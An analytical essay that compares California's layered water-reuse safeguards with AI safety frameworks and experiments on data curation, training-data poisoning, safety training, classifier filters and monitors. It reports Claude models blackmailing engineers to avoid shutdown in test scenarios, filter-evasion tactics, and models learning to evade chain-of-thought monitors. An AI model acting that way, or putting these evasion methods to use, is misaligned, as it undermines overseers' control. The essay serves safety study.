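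The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Summary of California's Water Reuse Guideline or Regulation* explains that an operating plant loses the credit for a process if monitoring can't show that the process is within its limits. A plant therefore loses as much credit for a broken meter as for a broken membrane. In Walkerton, by contrast, a missing chlorine reading had no consequences for the utility, because staff could write down 0.75 and carry on.

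The plant must maintain the full 20, 14 and 15 logs for at least 90% of its operating time each month, and 16, 10 and 11 logs at all times. If its control system detects that the plant has fallen below the lower set, the plant must automatically stop delivering water, without waiting for a manager to decide whether the problem is serious enough.

### A year at a full-scale plant

In *Reliability of pathogen control in direct potable reuse*, Pecson, Triolo and colleagues (2017) studied a demonstration plant that treated a million gallons (3.8 million litres) a day. The plant used ozone, biologically active carbon, microfiltration, reverse osmosis, and ultraviolet light with advanced oxidation. The co-authors included Haas and Trussell, who had written in 1998 that engineers knew too little about how treatment processes fail. The team's presentation of the results, *Public Health Protection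 in DPR* (Pecson and Triolo, 2017), reports an analysis of more than three million data points.

Throughout the year, the plant exceeded the 12, 10 and 10 logs that California then required for less direct forms of reuse. No failure seriously affected pathogen removal, so the team added hypothetical failures to a simulation. Each process failed completely once a year, for 15 minutes, one hour, eight hours or a full day. The virus calculation also included a chlorine step.

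| Yearly risk of infection | *Cryptosporidium* | Enterovirus |
|---|---|---|
| Median with no failures | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 67 trillion |
| Highest with one 24-hour failure per process | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 48,000 |
| US target | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The top row gives medians and the middle row gives maximums, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is so large that failures must account for nearly all of the risk. The figure of one in 20 billion assumes a year in which nothing goes wrong, so it is a poor guide to the risk people would actually face. The plant still met the target after the simulated failures, which is the useful result.

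Assuming one failure per process per year looks cautious for ordinary breakdowns. The plant had five processes with pathogen credits, and if each failed at random once a year on average, a year without any failures would have less than a 1% chance of happening. The assumption is less reassuring about common causes, because the scenario gives each process its own failure and includes no event that disables several together. One year without failures is also little evidence about events as rare as the rain before the Walkerton outbreak.

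In their 2023 paper, Pecson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which each process's performance did not depend on the processes before it. This is evidence that one failure does not set off another, but an outside event could still affect several processes.

### Putting the same questions to AI frameworks

An AI safety framework explains how a company will assess and manage severe risks from its models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and this section examines *Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Companies can voluntarily use the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

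| Framework | What the developer must establish | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Why the benefits of its models justify the risks | It commits to delay only in limited circumstances |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | That safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | It withholds the model, and halts development at the highest risk level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A safety case that a company governance body finds adequate | It withholds general release |
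| EU code, July 2025 | That risks are acceptable under criteria the developer sets, with a safety margin | It must not proceed, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model |

None of the AI frameworks sets a tolerable risk the way California does. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no maximum probability for such an event. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

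The frameworks are more specific about capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Like California's figures for raw sewage, these thresholds describe how dangerous the untreated source is. The frameworks don't give a number for how much of that danger the safeguards must remove.

No framework caps the credit for one safeguard either, although Anthropic does something similar to the strongest-barrier test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a safety case for its current models, built from numbered claims. One is that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", meaning that training has probably not produced a model with hidden harmful aims in all kinds of situations. Another is that if such misalignment did exist, the remaining safeguards would be only "somewhat likely"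 to prevent a catastrophe. For misalignment that is known, or that appears only in certain contexts, the equivalent rating is "likely". The report therefore depends heavily on its strongest barrier, and Anthropic deserves praise for making this visible.

Anthropic is the most concrete about using different mechanisms. For models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, it promises runtime filters, access controls, attack testing, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and intelligence about likely attackers. The EU code lists several kinds of safeguard as examples and lets developers choose among them.

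Safeguards listed separately may not count as separate barriers. Anthropic's (2026) notes on successive versions of the policy include a non-binding 2024 plan for four layers: access controls, immediate filters, slower monitoring, and rapid repair of newly discovered weaknesses. In one possible design for the monitoring layer, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This would save money and reduce false alarms. But Sonnet would receive only the conversations Haiku flagged, so the pair could catch no more than Haiku does alone. Under a rule like California's, the two models together should receive credit as one barrier at most.

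Anthropic's attack testing is the nearest thing to a validation study. Anthropic aimed to build an automated system that could find weaknesses in its filters at least as well as the hundreds of people in its reward programme. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October after comparing the system with reward programmes that tested its biological weapons filters from April to September. The automated system could also run every day, which would make it useful for operational monitoring.

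The policy sets no interval for checking filters, while California's equivalent interval is 15 minutes. Anthropic may well check its filters every minute, but under the policy no safeguard automatically loses credit when a check is missing. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months and to disclosing noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, including temporary ones. If a filter failed for a week, the public might learn of it months later.

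The stopping rules differ from California's in a similar way. None of the four frameworks specifies a reading from the running service that would shut it off. All four rely on people to judge, mostly before release, whether a model's safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision, but the board and an oversight trust must approve it too if the argument depends on competitors' models being just as risky. An annual outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

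### Adding up "unlikely"

OpenAI's 2026 work on safety cases for training proposes the same kind of structured argument as the risk report. Such arguments have to combine evidence, which again raises the problem of whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" claim with four other claims. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current models' behaviour each suggest that unnoticed pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how Anthropic trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

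Four moderately reassuring findings can justify a stronger conclusion if they would go wrong for different reasons. But Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the behavioural tests become weaker evidence, and so probably does some of the experience with earlier models, since much of it presumably comes from similar tests. Test recognition is therefore a common cause of failure for several pieces of evidence, as a storm can be for several filters. A safety case could list what would invalidate each piece of evidence and then check whether the conclusion holds without the strongest piece.

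### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic's framework used to have a firmer stopping rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that approach when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

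Anthropic explains in the current text that its earlier policy promised to keep its own models' risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

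Anthropic still commits to delay in one situation, when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to do so.

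A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and argued that the old text had made its conditions for pausing very clear. That is a fair description of the change, but whether the change was wrong depends on what competitors would do during a pause. Water suppliers rarely face this problem, because a utility that shuts a contaminated well usually has no rival ready to supply dirtier water to the same houses. However, every AI developer can use Anthropic's argument about competitors, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

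Nine months later, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can evidently hold back without a binding rule, but it can also resume whenever its own leaders are satisfied. California's automatic shut-off, by contrast, is mandatory. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

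### The objection that AI risk has no unit

A critic could still object that California's method can't work for AI. Engineers can count viruses in a litre of sewage, but there is no equivalent count of danger in a model, because one harmful answer may be trivial and another may help to kill thousands of people. Attackers also change their methods, so a miss rate measured in March may be wrong by April. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

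The best reply begins with how little water engineers measure directly. California's tolerable virus level is one virus in about three million litres, more than an Olympic swimming pool holds, and nobody tests for that at the tap. *Microbial Water Quality through a Full-Scale Advanced Wastewater Treatment Demonstration Facility* notes that even inside a plant, the incoming water often contains too few viruses to demonstrate a high reduction, and experts have no widely accepted substitute to measure instead. The 20-log figure is calculated from separate tests, a model of infection and an assumption that the reductions can be added together.

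The starting numbers are also uncertain. The Board based its virus target on norovirus, which laboratories usually detect by counting copies of its genes. It assumed that every copy came from an infectious virus. For enteroviruses, which laboratories can also grow, Pecson and colleagues found up to 10,000 gene copies for each infectious virus. After also accounting for disagreements about dose-response curves and whether to use the highest recorded concentration, they concluded that the norovirus target could reasonably be anywhere from 6-log to 16-log. They recommend 13-log, based on other viruses, and warn that excessive treatment wastes money without making people safer.

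A range of ten logs is a factor of ten billion, so California's number is less precise than it looks. It is still useful because the Board published the steps behind it, which let Pecson and colleagues identify the assumption they disagreed with and calculate how much it changed the result. An outsider can't check a phrase like "somewhat likely" in this way.

Several of California's rules would also work for AI without a unit of measurement like log reduction. A regulator could require a developer to redo its safety case with the strongest safeguard removed, to show that its main safeguards use different mechanisms, to stop relying on any safeguard whose daily test is missing, and to suspend a service automatically when too few safeguards remain. Only the 6-log cap needs such a unit, and the removal test serves much of the same purpose.

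The objection still has some force in two respects. First, the Board could deal with its uncertainty by choosing the highest estimate, because engineers know how to add three more logs of treatment. AI developers have no comparably dependable way to widen their safety margin, short of restricting the model or not releasing it. Second, a validation study for water stays useful for years because parasites don't change their tactics in response to it. People trying to misuse a model can, so a developer could let credits expire after a few weeks unless new attacks also fail. Hidden misalignment is harder to validate against, because nobody has a confirmed natural example to use as the test organism. Anthropic's deliberately bad training runs serve as a substitute, but researchers don't yet know how closely they resemble the real hazard.

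## Experiments on single AI safeguards, from training data to output

AI researchers have tested data curation, safety training and runtime filters, usually by attacking one safeguard at a time. These tests are roughly comparable to California's validation studies. Deployment monitoring is harder to test this way, because nobody knows how much real misuse or misbehaviour there was to find.

### Removing hazardous text before training

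*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving a dangerous subject out of a language model's training data keeps the model from learning it. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data and, for the others, first removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

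A program checked every document for keywords such as "pathogen". About 92% contained too few to be flagged and went straight into the training set. In the strict version, the researchers threw out the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the last phase of training and let nearly half of them back in. The screening took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

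O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the models never saw the options side by side, and there the curated models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't suffer.

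The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning the models, or training them further, on about 300 million tokens of it. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the curated models still resisted after 10,000. One rival method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text. As one would expect from source protection, knowledge that never entered the model is harder to recover than knowledge that later training has only suppressed.

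Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips, which might cost a hundred dollars to rent, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost. They expect good training material to be the main obstacle. Creating the dataset they used, with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000, and text about actual weapons would probably be harder to assemble.

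The protection failed when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions that a layperson could answer only with a particular scientific abstract. Given the abstract, the models trained on curated data answered well, as did the model trained on all the data. A search tool would have the same effect. The equivalent in a water system is a customer connecting a second, unprotected source at the tap after the supplier has protected the river.

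How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document by searching doesn't need a model to fetch it. But finding a paper is easier than understanding it, and people also use models to explain difficult papers. Circuit breaking did better here because it stopped models from using the abstract, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

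Data curation also seems to work better against some hazards than others. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular document. If they are right, curation can reduce misuse that requires specialist knowledge but will do little about such tendencies.

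These results come from models that were small even by 2025 standards and had no training as chatbots. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing biology from ordinary textbooks, and only experiments at larger scale can show whether it would.

### Poisoned documents

Source protection must also deal with deliberate contamination. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect them, hoping to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Earlier research assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

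Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed with the size of the model or its training data. About 250 were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The main backdoor they tested only made the model produce gibberish, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily a backdoor gets in than of how much damage one could do. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

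This is one of the clearest failures of the water comparison. A bucket of sewage that would ruin a well does little harm to people who drink from a large lake, because the lake dilutes it. In the poisoning experiments, the training data grew about fortyfold, diluting the poison by the same factor, but the poison worked just as well.

A developer should therefore consider the number of poisoned documents that get through, rather than their share of the total. If screening missed 1% of them at random, an attacker would have to plant about 25,000 documents instead of 250, a worthwhile 2-log improvement. But an attacker who could test documents against the screening would plant only those that passed. A keyword list for dangerous biology would not help, since a poisoned document needn't mention biology.

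### Safety training and unfamiliar situations

Safety training acts on what the model has already learned. Its main weakness is that good behaviour may not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced most of the problem to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while in the tests the model was acting on its own with software tools. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured its average rate of misbehavior across scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

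| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
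| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | not stated separately | 19% |

The rate in the second row fell by only a third, which is surprising because every example showed the right behaviour in nearly the same situation as the test. Adding the reasons helped far more. The advice conversations worked as well as the larger set of explained examples with less than a twenty-eighth of the material, even though the user faces the dilemma in these conversations and the AI only discusses it.

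The advice result is also easier to trust. If developers train a model on scenarios that closely resemble a test, a better score may mean only that the model has learned the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training scenarios. A water utility would get a similar result by disinfecting only the tap that the inspector samples. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

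Another method that carried over was training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) together with stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and gains of this kind survived later reinforcement learning. But Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that part of its good behaviour was attached to the Claude character rather than to the model as a whole.

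Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of another Anthropic team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods can carry over to new situations, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice.

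*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to attacks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and repeated the process. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits lasting many turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did less well.

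"Well-characterized" in the title is an important restriction, and Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), leaves it out of its own title. All ten problems already had public benchmarks. A problem that nobody has described yet has no benchmark, and good scores on the known problems could mislead developers, as clean coliform tests misled Milwaukee.

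Water treatment engineers can predict that a membrane with small enough pores will stop particles it was not tested on, because filtration depends on particle size. Nobody has found a comparable property of safety training that predicts which new situations it will cover.

### Runtime filters: attacks, refusals and cost

Runtime filters have the most detailed measurements, largely because a developer can attack them repeatedly and count the successes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. Its "constitution" is a set of rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable, and is separate from the document about Claude's character. Anthropic used the rules to generate many artificial examples and trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway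 through.

In an automated test of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past the model's own training, a 1.3-log reduction, but the system needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, looked for weaknesses in this design and found two. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among innocent material so that the first classifier didn't recognise it. They could also have the model answer in disguised language, which looked harmless to the second classifier because it read the answer without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that reads both the question and the answer.

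That improved protection but increased compute by half. Adding a lighter first check reduced compute again, because only suspicious exchanges then reach the larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to signals that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, but anything it doesn't pass on is not checked again.

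Anthropic paid people to attack each version. They had to find a single strategy to make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability if a strategy worked on more than five questions and produced at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
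|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is large and convincing. The improvement in protection is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final version were no stronger than the first, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Its apparent advantage over the two middle versions could easily be due to chance. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way.

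The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% needs similar caution, because most of it came before Cunningham and colleagues added their new ideas. When they rebuilt the older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Still, most users would never notice a filter that refuses one exchange in 2,000.

No miss rate in the table holds for every attacker. The paid participants found no strategy that beat the third version on all eight questions, but experts outside the reward programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the automated attack system that Anthropic completed in October 2026 did better than human participants in all but one comparison, within 48 hours.

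A successful attack can still make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A filter that forces attackers to use such disguises makes the answers they get less reliable, though a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

None of these tests covers a filter that isn't running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Contractors are not the general public, and nearly all those exchanges were probably harmless. But the classifiers' miss rate for that traffic was 100%, regardless of their results in attack tests. Daily operational monitoring that included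 the contractors' channel would have revealed the gap on the first day.

### What monitors catch, and how late

A monitor that reviews activity after the event has a delay as well as a miss rate. Anthropic's August risk report treats this kind of monitoring separately from measures that block an action before it happens. An AI agent that acts once every ten seconds will have taken 360 actions by the time a monitor with an hour's delay raises the alarm, so even a monitor that misses nothing could be too late to prevent the damage. Walkerton's laboratory results were also correct but late.

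Delay also complicates the figures for runtime filters. Cunningham and colleagues tested their best probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attackers and found an attack success rate of about 1.4%. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, even near the end, which they acknowledge may make the success rate look too low. The harm from a late flag depends on the content, since the first half of a recipe might be of little use, but one line would be enough to reveal a password.

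Miss rates are harder to measure. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) adds that the company had stopped cyberattacks and surveillance. These cases are good evidence that monitoring finds some serious misuse, but they can't show what share it finds, because the announcement doesn't include the people it missed. Surveys of waterborne outbreaks have the opposite gap, since they leave out the cases where the barriers worked.

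Researchers can get around this by planting cases whose answers they already know. They can then calculate a miss rate, but only for the kinds of evasion somebody thought to include. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes SLEIGHT-Bench, released in May 2026, as a set of transcripts written to exploit the blind spots of leading monitoring systems. Another approach is to simulate a model's deployment by replaying real conversations. The LessWrong digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that this measures misbehaviour more accurately.

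Many monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, which is becoming a weaker signal. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These monitors can't detect reasoning that a model never writes out, just as a turbidity meter can't detect viruses. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal signals directly, as the probe in Anthropic's runtime filter does.

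Models can also learn about the monitors. The LessWrong digest describes an experiment in which training data about chain-of-thought monitors, or about how researchers design tests, led models to evade the monitors and to score as safer on benchmarks. Water treatment has no equivalent problem, because parasites can't learn how a turbidity meter works. AI developers could curate their training data to remove detailed descriptions of their own monitors.

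### The same information from different users

Water suppliers can agree on what clean water is because a contaminant that harms one customer doesn't benefit another. Some people, such as those with weak immune systems, are more vulnerable, but a supplier can set its standard to protect them and everyone else will be safe too.

An AI developer can't do the same. A detailed answer about how a virus spreads may help one person design a vaccine and another plan an attack. If the developer sets its standard for the most dangerous user, it also withholds the answer from everyone with a good reason to ask. The developer therefore has to decide whose needs count before it can define "pure" training data. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that decision by using an existing benchmark to define hazardous content, and they acknowledge that real developers would face grey areas. Their strict filter discarded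 more than 8% of all documents to suppress one subject. The models' scores outside biology didn't change, but those scores don't show whether the models remained as useful to biologists.

One reply is to leave the knowledge out of the model and provide it only to selected people. O'Brien and colleagues note that a curated model's ability to use documents in a prompt, which attackers can exploit, is useful here. A provider could connect the model to a restricted library only when a trusted user is asking. A second method, described on the *Alignment Science Blog* in July 2026, confines dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, to separate modules inside a model. The developer can switch these modules on for some users and off for others.

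Both methods replace a single safety standard with several levels of access, so they depend on knowing which users to trust. Credentials will not be enough, because the users Anthropic blocked in September were scientists. A provider would also need to monitor trusted users, perhaps more closely than everyone else.

The difference also matters less for some material. Very few people need step-by-step instructions for producing a biological weapon, so a developer can aim to remove such text much as a water supplier aims to remove contaminants. General virology, chemistry and computer security are harder to handle because the same pages serve both harmful and legitimate uses.

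### When the weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, only data curation and safety training still protect the public, and the experiments suggest that curation is much more durable. Fine-tuning can undo existing post-training safeguards in a few hundred steps, sometimes without the user intending it, while the models trained on curated data resisted 10,000 steps. In practice, curation may therefore be the only one of the five barriers left on a published model. It does little against hazards that don't depend on specialist knowledge, and nothing against a user who supplies the missing documents.

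O'Brien and colleagues reply that curation makes tampering harder because the attacker has to obtain the right text. But only the first successful attacker has to do this, since that person can post the altered model online for others to download. A water utility can flush its pipes, but a developer can't recall those copies, so the barrier has to withstand the most capable person who tries, rather than the average one.

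A stronger reply is to make publication depend on a test. Before release, a developer could fine-tune its own model on the best hazardous material it can safely assemble, give it search tools, and keep the weights private if the model becomes dangerous. This resembles a California validation study, and in one respect it suits published models better than hosted ones, because the developer's version will never change after the test. Attack methods will improve, though, so the test would need a generous safety margin. If modular training proves reliable, a developer might instead publish the weights without the modules that hold the hazardous knowledge.

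Publishing weights has benefits that a ban would eliminate. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, both curated and uncurated, so that others can study what removing the data changed and look for attacks they missed. They also cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. During that time, developers and governments can observe what a closed model makes possible while its owner can still switch it off.

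## Experiments on stacked AI safeguards: do they miss the same cases?

Two studies from 2026 measured how often AI safeguards fail together. One used a fixed set of dangerous actions, and the other used prompts designed to beat the safeguards.

### Rules and AI judges on the same 560 dangerous actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested five runtime filters for AI agents that run commands and use software tools. The test set held 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that a filter should block, such as commands that steal data, expose passwords or destroy files. One filter used fixed rules to search the text of commands for known dangerous patterns. The other four were general-purpose language models acting as judges: Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from Anthropic, and a model from OpenAI.

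On their own, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, the rules missed 75 and Sonnet missed 95. The table shows the results for pairs.

| Pair | Actions both missed | Predicted by multiplication | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 6 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 | 10 | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 10 | 1.21 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 8 | 1.94 |
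| Rules and Opus | 7 | 8 | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 10 | 13 | 2.13 |

Of the dangerous actions, 5.2% got past both Haiku and Opus, nearly five times the 1.1% expected from multiplying their separate miss rates. The rules were a worse barrier than Haiku when used alone, but they worked much better in combination with Opus. Adding Haiku to Opus cut the number of missed actions from 59 to 29, while adding the rules cut it to 7, about as many as expected from multiplying the miss rates.

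The last column uses a measure that Yang introduced. It gives the number of independent layers, each about as good as the ones tested, that would produce the observed joint miss rate:

layers = ln (joint miss rate) ÷ average of ln (each safeguard's miss rate)

Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5%, so their score is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Two independent safeguards would score 2. Two equally good safeguards that missed exactly the same actions would score 1, because the second would add nothing. If one safeguard is better than the other, the lowest possible score is slightly above 1. A score above 2 means the pair failed together less often than independent safeguards would.

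In water engineers' units, Haiku and Opus are each worth about 1-log, and together they provide 1.3-log. The rules and Opus provide 1.9-log.

These results don't prove that rules and judges fail independently, because there were only seven joint misses and the score of 2.06 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5. The rules and judges did not pass Yang's formal test for independence, mainly because there was too little data. The correlations between rules and judges were close to zero, whereas every pair of judges was clearly positively correlated.

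### Independent but often blind

The three collections of actions covered different kinds of software, and the rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of them. In the third, which involved cloud services, user identities and automated software building, the rules missed 46 of 87 (52.9%) because nobody had written rules for most of those cases. Opus caught all but one of the 87, and the rules missed that one too. Opus was therefore the only safeguard that worked for more than half of these actions, much as filtration was the only real protection against *Cryptosporidium* in Milwaukee.

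Yang then added a set of rules for cloud services. The new rules cut the rule layer's misses by about a fifth, but the judges had already caught every action that these rules caught, so the number of joint misses stayed the same. A developer looking only at the rule layer's score would have seen a worthwhile improvement, even though the stack was no safer on these cases.

All three collections came from the same project as the rules, so Yang also tried a set of risky scripts from another research team. The rules missed 431 of 558, and the Claude judges missed between 336 and 407 each. On these scripts, the rules' misses and the judges' misses were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Most of the overlap seemed to come from scripts that were hard for every safeguard. The near-independence in the table may therefore not hold for material this unfamiliar.

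### A second vendor and a human reviewer

Yang found little sign that judges from different companies have different weaknesses, and reports no advantage from mixing vendors where the records are reliable. Pairs that combined the OpenAI model with a Claude model scored between 1.40 and 1.57 layers, somewhat above the Claude pairs, but the records for the OpenAI model were poor. A fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was tested with full records on two of the three collections and scored between 1.31 and 1.43 when paired with the other judges.

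Part of the OpenAI model's apparent advantage came from how referrals were scored. A judge could allow an action, block it, or refer it to a person, and in the figures so far, a referral counts as a catch. The OpenAI model referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. With referrals counted as catches, it missed only 1.4% of the dangerous actions, by far the best result of any judge. Its miss rate rises to 9.8%, which is ordinary among the judges, if referrals are counted as misses.

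Yang lists five conclusions as reversing with this choice, but in some of them the effect only shrank. For example, adding the OpenAI model to the three Claude judges seemed to catch 21 more dangerous actions, but 8 of those were referrals. When referrals didn't count as catches, the OpenAI model's correlation with the other judges rose, and about half of its advantage over the Claude pairs disappeared. The main finding held under this stricter count, with any two judges worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers and the rules plus a judge worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together missed 19 actions, and adding the rules reduced that to 2.

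How to count a referral depends on whether a competent person receives it. A referral protects no one if nobody acts on it, as in Walkerton, where the laboratory sent its results to a manager who kept them to himself. Even a diligent reviewer may not be an independent barrier. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view will tend to share its mistakes. A reviewer who judges the action first is more likely to catch what the machine missed.

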